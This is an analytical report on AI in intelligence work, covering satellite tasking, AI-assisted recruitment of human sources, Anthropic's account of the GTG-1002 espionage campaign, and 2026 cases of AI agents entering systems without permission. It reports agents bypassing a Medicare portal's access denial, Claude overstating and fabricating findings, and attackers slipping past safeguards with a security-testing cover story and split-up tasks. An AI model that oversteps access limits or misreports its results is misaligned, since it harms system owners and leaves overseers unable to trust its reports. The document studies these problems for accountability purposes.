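Taking photographs at random also makes deception harder. A rival who knows a fixed timetable can move launchers between passes. One who learns that radio traffic attracts cameras can put a noisy transmitter at a dummy base and move the real unit quietly. Software that chooses targets by feasibility has a similar weakness, since a rival can wait for cloudy days. Skipping a cloudy scene is usually sensible for an optical camera, but the record should show the skip so that an analyst doesn't later mistake the gap for a day without activity.

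Human collection managers also tend to point satellites at places where they see activity, but their hunches differ, which spreads the satellites around a little. A single ranking rule can repeat the same mistake across a whole constellation. The NRO's plan to evaluate Sentient might not have revealed this problem. The agency wanted to link analysts' reports more closely to the collection that Sentient directed, which would show how useful the photographs were but not what the satellites had missed, because analysts can't report on photographs that were never taken.

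### Who answers for a missed observation

Suppose West's unit leaves while the satellites are photographing East. Nobody decided against photographing West, because nobody considered it. The NRO's director is formally responsible for carrying out the agency's missions, as he acknowledged in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Roger Mason*. Congress can therefore question him, but he won't be able to explain the miss unless he knows which earlier decision caused it.

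Officials may have given West too low a priority. The manager may have approved a ranking rule that relied too heavily on past sightings. Testers may have accepted a cloud detector that mistakes snow for cloud, or a duty officer may have ignored a warning that West had not been photographed for a week. None of them chose that day's schedule, but each made a decision that someone can examine.

A missed departure doesn't prove that any of them was negligent. Scolese said that the NRO can check whether its AI works correctly, but that proving it found the best solution "remains difficult". Investigators should judge the schedule by what the service knew at the time. They could give experienced planners the same information, without telling them what happened next, and see whether the planners would have photographed West. To do this, investigators need a log of the photographs the software dropped,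 what replaced them and how it ranked both. Sentient's visual interface would have helped only if it also showed the options that the software rejected.

A service can also make someone responsible before anything goes wrong. It could let the software choose individual photographs but require a named officer's approval before the software leaves any important site unseen for more than, say, four days. The officer would make far fewer decisions than if he approved every image. If the unit then left West on the sixth day, the record would show who had accepted the gap and what he knew at the time.

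## AI in recruiting and running human sources

Case officers are the intelligence officers who recruit and run human sources. If they handle a source badly, the source may be killed, whereas a badly chosen satellite target usually wastes only a photograph. Intelligence services accept the risk to sources because a person inside a foreign ministry can report what an image cannot show, such as why a missile commander has cancelled leave.

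Two recent proposals describe how AI could share the case officer's work. SCSP's *The Digital Case Officer* (2025), which draws on workshops with former intelligence officers, lawyers and people from the AI industry, recommends a "human-machine team" in which software does much of the searching and early conversation. Thomas Mulligan, a RAND researcher and former CIA case officer, published *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026) in *Studies in Intelligence*, the CIA's journal. He calls the article "normative, not positive", because it is about what services ought to do and makes few claims about what they do now.

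Most public evidence of current practice concerns America's rivals. According to SCSP, Israel's security service said in 2024 that Iranian operatives had posed online as Israelis, including job recruiters, to find spies. Microsoft reported that Iran's Revolutionary Guards had used language models to help deceive people online. In these accounts, AI helps write the messages, but people still run the operations.

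### Five stages and who acts in each

Recruiting a source usually takes months or years. Both proposals divide the work into roughly these stages:

| Stage | What the case officer does | What AI could support | What AI could do alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Spotting** | Finds people with access to secrets | Rank candidates for her to consider | Choose whom to approach |
| **Assessing** | Judges whether a person is suitable and why he might cooperate | Draft a profile, with the evidence for it | Keep gathering information about him |
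| **Developing** | Builds a relationship | Suggest topics before a meeting | Chat with him for months under a false identity |
| **Recruiting** | Asks him to work for the service | Prepare her for his objections | Make the offer |
| **Handling** | Questions, pays and protects him | Compare his reports with other intelligence | Send him questions and safety advice |

SCSP wants a person to decide, at a minimum, whom to target, whether to recruit him, whether to give him high-risk tasks, and whether to take any other step with serious legal, diplomatic or moral risks. Software could hold the conversations between those decisions. The CIA forecasts that officers will manage teams of AI agents, which would fit this arrangement, but it has not said that those agents would talk to sources.

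In a fictional scenario set in 2028, which SCSP had a language model write, software picks out a researcher in a foreign ministry and a case officer authorises contact. The software then chats with the researcher under a false identity for about a week, until he offers a secure way to stay in touch and the officer takes over.

The officer approved the contact but not the individual messages. If one of them draws out something the service didn't know, the software has collected intelligence autonomously before anyone has recruited the researcher. He could be arrested for answering a question about his laboratory even if nobody ever asks him to spy. SCSP's four decisions do not clearly include the decision to move from small talk to secrets. A service could close this gap by requiring an officer's approval before the software first asks a question the researcher isn't allowed to answer.

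SCSP is also inconsistent about how much of the persuasion software can do. It describes software that builds trust and delivers recruitment pitches, but also says an algorithm "cannot perform" the task of winning enough trust to make someone betray his country.

### The persuasion experiments

The best recent evidence on AI persuasion comes from outside espionage. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell them whether the persuader was a person or an AI system. A control group chatted about a non-political topic.

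AI shifted opinions by about 13 points more than the control conversation, and every human group did worse:

| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
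| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write and how quickly. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. A service that trained software only to persuade would therefore do little to make it tell sources the truth.

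The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI system or to one of 18 professional canvassers. Compared with the control group, AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

Most of the effect on opinions later faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the charity conversations, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

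### Why betrayal is different

A donor in this experiment could lose at most £1, while a source can lose his freedom or his life. A source must also decide before every meeting, perhaps for years, whether to keep cooperating, so a change of mind that fades within months is of little use. The participants had volunteered for a study and had no particular reason to suspect the stranger they were talking to, whereas an official with access to secrets has probably been warned about strangers who try to befriend him.

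The AI's main advantage, its ability to give long, well-informed replies, may also matter less in recruiting. Extra facts can change someone's opinion of a policy, but a person considering espionage also wants to know whether he will be safe and whether the service will keep its word, and more facts can't settle either question.

Supporters of the digital case officer could answer that a service only needs to persuade the few officials who are receptive. SCSP imagines software holding hundreds of conversations at once to find them. If one official in a thousand would agree, an officer who approaches ten will probably find nobody, while software that approaches a thousand will find one on average.

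But the software also approaches the other 999. If one in a hundred reports the contact, the rival's security service receives about ten reports. It can compare the false identities and the wording, and perhaps work out which ministry interests the recruiting service. It may also treat the approaches as one large campaign, even if the recruiting service considered each conversation low-risk. The recruited official is in more danger as a result, though he knew nothing about the other conversations.

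Mulligan more modestly suggests that case officers use a secure language model as a sounding board before meeting a source. This is decision support, and an officer can discard bad advice. But the experiments provide only weak evidence that it would make her more persuasive. The debaters' coaching tool let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place, but they improved by only about one point, which could have been chance. Advice about a particular source might help more, but the experiments didn't test that.

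### Invented reports

Sources can use AI to deceive the service. Mulligan warns that a source who has lost his access, or wants more money, could give a language model the names and office structures he knows and have it invent plausible reports. In the past, few people had the skill to keep up such a story. Convincing false photographs and documents usually required an intelligence agency's help, but widely available software can now make them. Mulligan thinks sources may already be doing this, though he cites no case.

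Invented reports can give the analyst studying the missile unit the same false confirmation as the lorry driver's story. Two fabricators who have never met might use a chatbot that draws on the same local posts about a closed road, and both might then report that the unit is about to leave. Fabricators may also learn from the officers' questions what the service expects to hear, which makes it easier to invent a report it will believe.

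A case officer can learn more from a source's specific claims than from his general ones. A source who guesses whether a unit will leave this month has a fair chance of being right. If he names the one night in the next thirty when railway wagons will arrive for its launchers, he would have only about a 3% chance of being right by guessing, and the officer can check the claim against satellite images.

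Mulligan also proposes using AI-controlled drones to check that sources work where they claim and meet the people they say they meet. This could amount to autonomous collection against the service's own sources, and a drone might expose a source if his colleagues noticed it. Using software to compare a source's reports with existing files is less risky, but it will catch only lies that contradict what the service already knows.

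### The 98% lie detector

Mulligan cites software that could tell liars from truth-tellers with 98% accuracy in a laboratory, but says performance in the field "would doubtless be less impressive".

The figure comes from Yuan, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Deception detection based on micro-expression and feature selection methods*. Their software classifies videos using facial movements, gaze, head position and micro-expressions (brief, involuntary changes in the face). It scored 98.07% on one public collection and 98.23% on another. They call the first collection "real-life", so "laboratory" may be the wrong word for where it was filmed. Mulligan's caution is still justified, because sorting videos from an existing collection is easier than judging a new person in a secret meeting.

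People detect lies only about 54% of the time, so even a much weaker system could be an improvement. *Development of an Enhanced Machine Learning Model for Deception Detection* (2026) reports 88% accuracy from combining facial and language cues in 3,720 real-life samples. The 88% and 98% figures don't show which system is better, because the systems used different material.

A real source may be terrified whether or not he is lying, and a fabricator can rehearse his story. An honest source may also repeat a false rumour. If he wrongly believes that the commander has cancelled leave, his report will be false even though he would pass a perfect lie detector.

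Small error rates also add up. Suppose the software flags 2% of honest answers as lies and a truthful source answers 50 questions. If the errors are independent, the software has a 64% chance of flagging at least one of his answers. An officer who treats a single flag as proof would soon drop many of her honest sources.

Accuracy matters even more for Mulligan's proposal that an "AI officer" handle the first contact with walk-ins, people who arrive uninvited and offer information. Most are fabricators, mentally ill, sent by a rival service or otherwise unhelpful, but some of the most valuable sources began this way. Imagine that 10 of 500 walk-ins have real secrets and tell the truth, while the other 490 lie, and that the AI officer relies on lie detection:

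| Accuracy | Truthful walk-ins turned away | Liars let through |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 0.2 | 9.8 |
| 88% | 1.2 | 58.8 |

At 98% accuracy, case officers would meet about 20 people, half of them genuine. At 88%, they would meet about 68 and miss one of the ten real sources, possibly the best one. A mentally ill person who believes his own story could pass at either level. Using software only to advise on the order and setting of meetings would keep more of the benefit with less risk, since nobody would be turned away based on its output alone.

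### Whether human sources become more valuable

Mulligan expects AI to make human sources more valuable. If many countries can buy sharp satellite images and software to analyse them, none of them gains much of an advantage. He compares this to horse racing, where gamblers with statistical models once made enormous profits. Now that every serious gambler has such models, the remaining advantage increasingly comes from instinct and judgement. In intelligence, a source who knows what a foreign leader intends could provide a similar advantage.

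He also expects AI to flood technical collection with false material. In his example, a country generates ten fake phone calls for every real one of intelligence value, so a call intercepted at random has only a one in eleven chance of being real. A human source may not know what was said, but might know whether the call took place.

This is a good argument for having some human sources, though each could vouch for only a few calls. It is a weaker argument for recruiting many more, because Mulligan himself expects AI to make surveillance of case officers cheaper and more effective. Each source's information may become more valuable but more dangerous to obtain, and a service could reasonably respond by running fewer sources.

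He also argues that as AI becomes more persuasive, people have reason to put less trust in messages they don't hear in person. This counts against the digital case officer, because a foreign official can apply the same reasoning to a sympathetic stranger online. If services use software for many such approaches, even people who want to cooperate may refuse to believe anyone they haven't met.

### Promises, protection and lies

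Ethical services have obligations to the people who spy for them. According to SCSP, officers should not promise what they can't deliver, should make sure sources understand the risks, and should be ready to get a source or his family out if the source is at risk of being exposed.

Suppose the missile unit's clerk asks whether his daughter will be safe, and the software replies, "We will look after her." Nobody has approved an evacuation, found a country to take her or set aside any money. The clerk can't know this, and may copy a document that night because of the reply. The service should treat the promise as its own, since it chose to let software speak for it. Blocking the word "promise" wouldn't be enough, because a reassurance without that word can commit the service just as firmly. An officer should write or approve any reply about money, safety, family or escape.

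Protecting a source also requires people who can act. Software might help an officer decide what to do by flagging that the clerk has stopped writing at his usual times. But if it sends the clerk wrong safety advice directly, an officer who reads the log an hour later may be too late, so having a human on the loop is a poor safeguard when the harm can't be undone.

Case officers also lie, so deception alone doesn't distinguish AI from them. SCSP argues that AI is different in kind because it feels no empathy or remorse, and might pretend to love someone or exploit a death in their family if that worked. Some human officers may feel little remorse either, which is one reason services have rules and supervisors. But a human officer decides whether to tell a lie and can explain that decision. When software composes the lie during a conversation, the officer may have approved only the aim of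 gaining the person's trust.

Software can improve accountability by keeping every word of its exchanges with a source, whereas an officer's report of a private meeting depends on her memory and honesty. SCSP wants agencies to log every message and name a responsible officer for each operation, such as the head of the local CIA station. It also suggests having the software record a reason for each message, though a model's account of its own reasoning may not be accurate.

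A complete log is useful only if someone reads it in time. SCSP says one case officer could oversee dozens of these relationships. If she had 60 conversations with ten messages a day in each, she would have 48 seconds per message in an eight-hour day and no time left to meet anyone. She would need to read only a sample of the small talk if the software stopped and waited for her whenever a conversation turned to secrets, promises or danger.

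## The espionage campaign run largely by AI in 2025

An intelligence service that can't recruit a source inside a foreign ministry may try to break into the ministry's network and take documents instead. On 13 November 2025 Anthropic disclosed a campaign of this kind against about 30 organisations, in which its Claude model did most of the work. The company attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that it calls GTG-1002. This is the main public case of autonomous collection against foreign targets.

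Almost everything known about the campaign comes from Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic had unusually good evidence because the attackers' instructions passed through its service. But it couldn't see what they did by hand or with other AI models, and it sells the model whose abilities the report describes.

### Who decided what

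Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days it banned accounts, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed only a "handful" of successful intrusions. Some coverage confused the number of targets with the number of intrusions. CyberScoop, for example, wrote that Anthropic claimed the group had breached at least 30 organisations.

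The group built its own software around Claude Code, a version of Claude that can write programs and run other tools. This software divided each operation into small jobs, gave them to separate copies of Claude and kept track of the results. The operators told Claude that they worked for security companies and were testing defences. Each job looked legitimate on its own, so the copy of Claude doing it had little sign of the larger purpose.

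According to Anthropic, people and the model divided the work roughly like this:

| Stage | What people decided | What Claude did without step-by-step approval |
|---|---|---|
| **Choosing targets** | Which organisations to enter | Very little |
| **Exploring** | Nothing until Claude reported back | Mapped networks and identified the most valuable databases |
| **Breaking in** | Whether to go ahead | Found weaknesses, prepared the intrusion and wrote up its findings for approval |
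| **Going further inside** | Whether to enter particularly sensitive systems | Worked out which stolen passwords opened which systems |
| **Taking data** | What to take away and keep | Searched databases, extracted data and sorted it by intelligence value |
| **Keeping records** | Nothing | Documented the whole operation |

Much of the right-hand column is autonomous collection, because Claude chose which internal systems to examine and then examined them. The operators were in the loop at a few important steps and at most on the loop in between. Anthropic describes one of those steps inconsistently. It first says that people authorised the use of stolen passwords to move through a network, but later says that they only reviewed the passwords and approved access to sensitive systems.

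In a shorter post with the same title, Anthropic put the number of critical human decisions at "perhaps 4-6" per campaign. The full report estimates that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one of its examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding a way into a network, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the intrusion. In another, Claude spent two to six hours on a database, and a person spent five to twenty minutes on review.

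If each target needed six decisions of 20 minutes, one person could make all the decisions for 30 targets in 60 hours, or a week and a half of work. This estimate excludes the time needed to build the software and check Claude's claims, but it shows why a small team could pursue so many organisations at once.

The database example also shows that approval can come late. Claude downloaded the results to a "local system" and sorted them before anyone approved what to take. Anthropic doesn't specify whose system this was. If it belonged to the attackers, the data had already left the victim, and the person approving the theft was only deciding what to keep.

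### A collector that judges its own finds

In an ordinary intelligence service, one office steals files and another works out what they mean. In the attack on one technology company, Claude did both jobs, searching the databases, picking out proprietary information and grading what it found by intelligence value.

Combining collection and analysis saves time. Suppose a service sends an AI agent into the railway company's network to learn whether the missile unit is about to leave. The agent finds the booking for "agricultural machinery", infers that the flatcars may be for launchers, and looks up the departure date a minute later. An analyst waiting for the next delivery of stolen files might not have asked for that date until the train had left.

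A mistake in analysis can become a gap in collection. If the agent takes the booking at face value, it won't look for the date, and the analyst may never learn that the booking exists. Suppose the agent reads 10,000 files, of which 20 matter, and flags 100, including 15 of the 20. An analyst can read all 100 in a few days. But if she then checks 200 of the remaining 9,900 at random, she has only about a 10% chance of finding any of the five that the agent missed. She would do better to search the rejected files herself with different terms, but she can do that only if the agent copied them or still has access.

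### Invented findings

Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally fabricated data. It claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, and presented publicly available information as critical discoveries. The operators had to check its claims carefully, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Anthropic did not publish how often these errors happened.

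A false password is the easiest of these errors to catch, because it fails when someone tries it. A service can catch an invented quotation by requiring the original file with every claim. Public information that the agent labels as secret is harder to catch, because the file is real and the quotation is accurate. As with the lorry driver's story, an analyst who already has the text from a newspaper may count one source as two. She may also give the information extra weight because she believes the rival tried to hide it.

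False claims also weaken human control of the operation, because the person who approved an intrusion was reviewing Claude's own account of what it had found. If a service approves an intrusion into a ministry because the software overstated what was inside, it takes a diplomatic risk for nothing. Errors in Claude's records could also spread to other teams, since there were signs that the group later handed its access to them.

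Later attackers have tried to address this problem. One group in Anthropic's 2026 threat report instructed its agents to require evidence for the weaknesses they claimed to find, and another had findings retested before adding them to a report. These checks suit technical claims, because a method of entry either works or doesn't. They would not show whether a general's email about moving on Friday reflected a decision or a suggestion his superiors had already rejected.

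### The objections

Security companies usually publish indicators of compromise, technical traces such as internet addresses that help other organisations look for the same intruder. Anthropic published none for GTG-1002. A security consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* rated the result "90% Flex 10% Value". BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) reported that Anthropic also did not answer requests for technical information, and quoted researchers who thought the company had exaggerated or even invented the story.

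There may be good reasons to withhold such details, including an unfinished investigation or victims' privacy. But without the details, outsiders can't confirm the intrusions, and defenders can't easily check whether the same group has entered their networks.

The evidence for Chinese sponsorship is just as hard to examine. Anthropic has "high confidence" in this attribution, but The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025) pointed out that the company did not disclose how it identified the hackers. SC Media added that no government intelligence agency had publicly corroborated the attribution. American analysts have to explain their confidence levels, and by that standard Anthropic's assessment is incomplete, though it may still be correct.

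China rejected the accusation the next day. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian said he was not familiar with the specifics, called such accusations groundless and said that China opposes hacking (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on November 14, 2025*, 2025). An analyst can learn very little from this response, since a government would probably say the same whether or not it had sponsored the campaign.

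Anthropic's estimate that AI did 80 to 90% of the work has attracted the most doubt, partly because of confusion about what it measures. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*, the security researcher Dan Tentler asked why models give these attackers what they want 90% of the time when other users get refusals and nonsense. The estimate covers AI's share of the work and does not measure how often Claude obeyed or succeeded.

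Anthropic based the estimate on the pace of the operation, the number of requests and patterns of activity. These are good evidence that software was doing the work, since no person types several requests a second. They are weaker evidence that the AI was using judgement, because simple programs are fast too. Anthropic also first reported thousands of requests per second in its post, then corrected this a day later to thousands of requests in total at the peak, often several per second. The company saw only the use of Claude, so it may have missed human work that would lower the AI's share.

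Even an exact percentage would be a poor measure of control. If people take five of an operation's 1,000 steps, AI has done 99.5% of the work, but people may still have chosen the target and decided to break in.

Bob Rudis of the security firm GreyNoise accepted that AI speeds up some attacks, but thought the campaign mainly showed familiar trends. He has a point about the methods, since the attackers relied mostly on standard, freely available security tools. The low success rate, which SC Media put at roughly 10 to 17%, also suggests limits. SC Media noted that it could reflect either good defences or weaknesses in the AI-driven approach. For espionage, though, a few successes may be enough, particularly when failed attempts take so little effort.

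Anthropic stood by its account. When Logan Graham, the head of its frontier red team, testified before a House subcommittee a month later, his disclosure form still called the campaign "CCP-sponsored", meaning sponsored by the Chinese Communist Party. The House Committee on Homeland Security's announcement of the hearing described the operation as "partially autonomous", which fits the evidence better than the phrase "without substantial human intervention" in Anthropic's post.

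Errors also appeared in official summaries. The Congressional Research Service's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence and Cyberattacks* (2026), written for members of Congress, states that the group "targeted the code behind" Claude. According to Anthropic, the group used Claude to attack other organisations. The difference matters to legislators because protecting a model's code from theft and stopping customers from misusing the model are separate problems.

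### Later cases

By September 2026, there was evidence beyond GTG-1002 that AI could run large parts of an intrusion. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and includes indicators of compromise for several of them. Anthropic found that state services, criminals and lone activists had all adopted GTG-1002's methods, sometimes with publicly available software.

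One group, GTG-20006, appears to be Russian. Anthropic's attribution is consistent with public reporting that links it to the hacking group Midnight Blizzard. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and was particularly interested in military drones. A person made each targeting decision. Claude helped extract and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data, and some scheduled programs kept collecting data from victims' online storage without human involvement.

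The group that Anthropic calls GTG-10007 went further in combining collection with analysis. Thirteen AI agents visited chosen websites on a schedule, including public American military and government sites, and downloaded material. Other software summarised the material, scored it in the style of an intelligence report and delivered digests to a portal. The agents kept working while their owners were away. Much of this was open-source collection, which is less intrusive than entering a network, but the system carried out most of the intelligence cycle without a person.

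Companies other than Anthropic have reported similar changes. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers moving from early experiments with generative AI to "industrial-scale" use. In September, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), the group reported that a suspected criminal had used AI agents to steal thousands of credentials in under six hours, and that the agents fixed their own technical problems along the way.

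More autonomy doesn't necessarily mean more harm. Anthropic found that a person had directed every step in several of the most serious intrusions. In most of Anthropic's cases, people still choose targets and review results, so these cases resemble GTG-1002 more than the scheduled agents.

### Working out who is behind an intrusion

Defenders start a threat assessment by identifying the intruder, and an attack's sophistication used to be a useful clue. Skilled, simultaneous attacks on many organisations required a large team, which often meant a government. Anthropic now warns that sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is responsible. Its separate study of 832 accounts it banned for malicious cyber activity also challenges the assumption that technical skill shows how dangerous an attacker is.

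Suppose states used to run 90 of every 100 sophisticated campaigns. An analyst who knew only that a new campaign was sophisticated could call state involvement "very likely" on the American scale. If AI lets criminals and amateurs run 90 such campaigns instead of 10, while states still run 90, the chance of state involvement falls to 50%, or "roughly even". The same evidence would then support a much weaker judgement.

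The number of intrusions is misleading in a similar way. A rival may make more attempts only because each one takes fewer resources, so a service that detects 30 attempts where it used to detect three may wrongly conclude that it has become a priority.

The remaining clues about who was behind GTG-10007 are mixed. Its operators spoke Chinese, and what they collected matched state intelligence priorities. But two of them were undergraduates, and the operators focused their hands-on intrusions on victims inside China while using automated workflows to target foreign governments. They could be contractors, students hoping for a contract, or a criminal group interested in selling secrets. Anthropic called the operation espionage but did not name a government sponsor.

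Attacks that use AI can also leave better clues. When attackers use a commercial model, its developer may have a record of their instructions, which can reveal what they wanted as well as what they did. A state that spies with a foreign company's model is in effect showing that company its targets. Attackers can avoid this by running an openly available model on their own computers. They can also steal another customer's access, so that the developer's records at first point to that customer.

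### Spying or preparing to attack

An intruder with a hidden connection to a railway's network can read timetables and may later be able to stop the trains. A defender who discovers the connection has to judge whether it is meant for spying or sabotage. The systems the intruder explores are normally helpful evidence, since a spy needs the bookings and a saboteur needs the signals. But an AI agent can explore everything with almost no extra effort, so it may map the signals simply because it could reach them.

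In this example, the defender initially thinks there is a 10% chance that an intruder is preparing sabotage. Saboteurs map the signals 90% of the time. Human spies do so 10% of the time because they have little reason to, while AI agents sent to spy do so 60% of the time:

| If the intruder is not a saboteur, it is | Chance of sabotage once the defender finds that it has mapped the signals |
|---|---|
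| A human spy | 50% |
| An AI agent sent to spy | 14% |

A defender who still expects human spies will put the chance of sabotage at roughly even when it is really about one in seven. Just before a summit or during a border crisis, that mistake could lead the defender to counterattack instead of protest. The defender may also make the opposite mistake: after several harmless discoveries in the signalling network, they may dismiss the one that really is preparation for war.

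The intentions behind an intrusion can also change after it happens. If the spies hand their access to another team, as GTG-1002 may have done, the second team could have a different purpose, and even a correct assessment of the first team would then be out of date.

Automated defence leaves less time to resolve this. Kraprayoon and Ee report in *When AI runs the operations* that the White House promised in March 2026 to adopt AI agents for network "defense and disruption". If a defender's software disrupts a computer abroad, it may harm a hospital or company whose machine the intruder was using. Balsillie Papers' *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* recommends explicit thresholds at which a person must step in and records that others can audit. A sensible threshold would let software immediately close a connection inside the defender's own network but require approval before it acts on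 anyone else's.

The service that sends the agent can also reduce the danger. It can forbid the agent to enter systems that control trains, power or nuclear forces, even when a stolen password would open them. The rival won't know about this rule, but it will have fewer intrusions to find in those systems.

### Operator, state or developer

The operators of GTG-1002 are the easiest to hold responsible in principle, though nobody has publicly named them. They chose the targets, lied to the model about the purpose and approved the intrusions. Claude carried out most of the steps, but that doesn't excuse the operators, because they built the system to work that way.

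A state is responsible under international law when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its obligations. *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (Coco and Rotondo, 2025) covers the main routes to attribution: conduct by state organs, such as an intelligence service; by bodies that exercise governmental authority; and by private groups acting on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. For private groups, the International Court of Justice requires that the state had effective control of the particular operation, which is difficult to prove. A state organ's acts generally count as the state's even when the organ exceeds its orders. No general rule of international law forbids espionage itself, although a particular operation may violate a state's sovereignty or another rule. There is no agreed standard of proof for cyber operations, and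 states can usually avoid an international court by refusing consent to its jurisdiction.

It is unclear from Anthropic's phrase "state-sponsored" which of these routes would apply. Just Security describes many Chinese hacking groups as businesses that break into a wide range of organisations and sell what they find to government and commercial customers. It argues that GTG-1002 fits this pattern. The state could be responsible if the group acted on an official's orders. But if the group chose its own targets and offered the files for sale afterwards, a state purchase would not by itself show that the state had directed the theft.

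The question of control is harder when an AI agent does something nobody ordered. This is a realistic concern, since AI companies' own agents entered real systems without permission in 2026. Suppose an intelligence service tells its agent only to read a railway's bookings, and the agent crashes the signals. The state would have little basis for disowning the act, because the service is a state organ and the law doesn't treat software as a separate actor that could take the blame. If a contractor ran the agent, the victim would have to show that the state controlled the operation that caused the crash, and the state could reply that it had asked only for bookings.

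International Law Blog's *Artificial Intelligence, Causation and State Responsibility in Cyberspace* (2026) argues that evidence of intention may not exist when AI makes many of the choices, so the law has to rely more on effects, causation and foreseeability. In the railway example, investigators would consider whether the crash would have happened without the agent and whether the agent's users should have expected such a crash. A service that had seen its agent wander into control systems during tests could hardly claim that the crash was unforeseeable. This approach also gives services a reason to test their agents and keep the results, although a careless service might avoid testing for the same reason.

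Anthropic's responsibility is different because it neither chose the victims nor wanted the intrusions. But it built the model, and a fairly simple cover story got past its safeguards. Blocking that story altogether is difficult because genuine security testers make similar requests. A single copy of Claude also had too little information to identify the plan. Anthropic could see activity across whole accounts, so it is reasonable to expect more from its monitoring than from any one refusal.

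The sustained activity eventually triggered detection, but Anthropic has not published when the campaign began, so outsiders can't judge whether the company reacted quickly. They can at least expect a developer to explain how long misuse lasted, which safeguard failed and when it warned the victims. Graham told Congress that companies need "good and quick and sensitive channels" for sharing information about new AI threats, according to Axios. Such channels would also let a government compare a developer's evidence with its own before anyone publicly accuses another state.

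## AI agents that entered real systems without permission in 2026

People chose the targets in the GTG-1002 campaign, but in 2026 AI agents also entered outside computer systems that nobody had told them to enter. AI developers were training or testing these agents, which were not working for intelligence services. The incidents are relevant here because they are the best-documented cases of AI obtaining data without authorisation. The developers had records of what their agents did and published some of their findings, which an intelligence service would rarely do.

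### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending in Australia. According to BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal*, the company was training its models to answer questions about Australian health data and government spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then tried a government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. When the portal denied its request, the agent bypassed the restriction and retrieved both public and non-public files.

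OpenAI later told Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. The company found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, personal information or passwords. The portal held only aggregated statistics, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct consequences minor. But the agent did what a spy would do in a foreign network, and it went slightly beyond reading by creating a file.

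Official descriptions of the incident's extent differ. In September, officials said that the agent had also used three other government websites, but only to read public information with authorised access. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the prime minister's November media release as saying that the agent "had infiltrated government websites", in the plural. The government has not published its findings, so outsiders can't tell whether it learned of further intrusions or chose a stronger word.

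### From the act to the apology

In late November the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the incident. With the timeline that Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) drew from them, it is possible to separate the intrusion from its discovery, its notification and the public answer for it:

| Event | Date in Australia | Days after the intrusion |
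|---|---|---|
| The agent enters the portal | 19 June (18 June in the United States) | 0 |
| OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | By 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 10 September | 83 |
| The prime minister's office learns of it | About 19 September | 92 |
| The government tells the public | 24 September | 97 |
| OpenAI answers questions at a parliamentary hearing | 6 October | 109 |

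Neither the government nor OpenAI knew about the intrusion for up to 54 days. The government's systems did not detect it, and OpenAI found it only by searching back through what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI had started reviewing past incidents because its agents broke into another company, Hugging Face, in July. Without that second, much more conspicuous intrusion, the first might not have been discovered.

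OpenAI then took another 29 days to tell Australia. During that time its chief executive, Sam Altman, met the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, and the intrusion did not come up, according to Guardian Australia reporting relayed in *Culmea ironiei* by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3. It is unclear from that account whether Altman knew about the intrusion.

The notification was easy to overlook. OpenAI emailed it at 2.42 in the morning to an address where members of the public can report security problems, and said it concerned a "security vulnerability". Staff checked the inbox once a day and opened the email almost 36 hours later. They then spent a weekend and two working days confirming that the weakness existed. The government was therefore responsible for most of the nine-day delay between the email and the prime minister's office hearing about it, although a phone call from OpenAI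 to a senior official would probably have shortened it.

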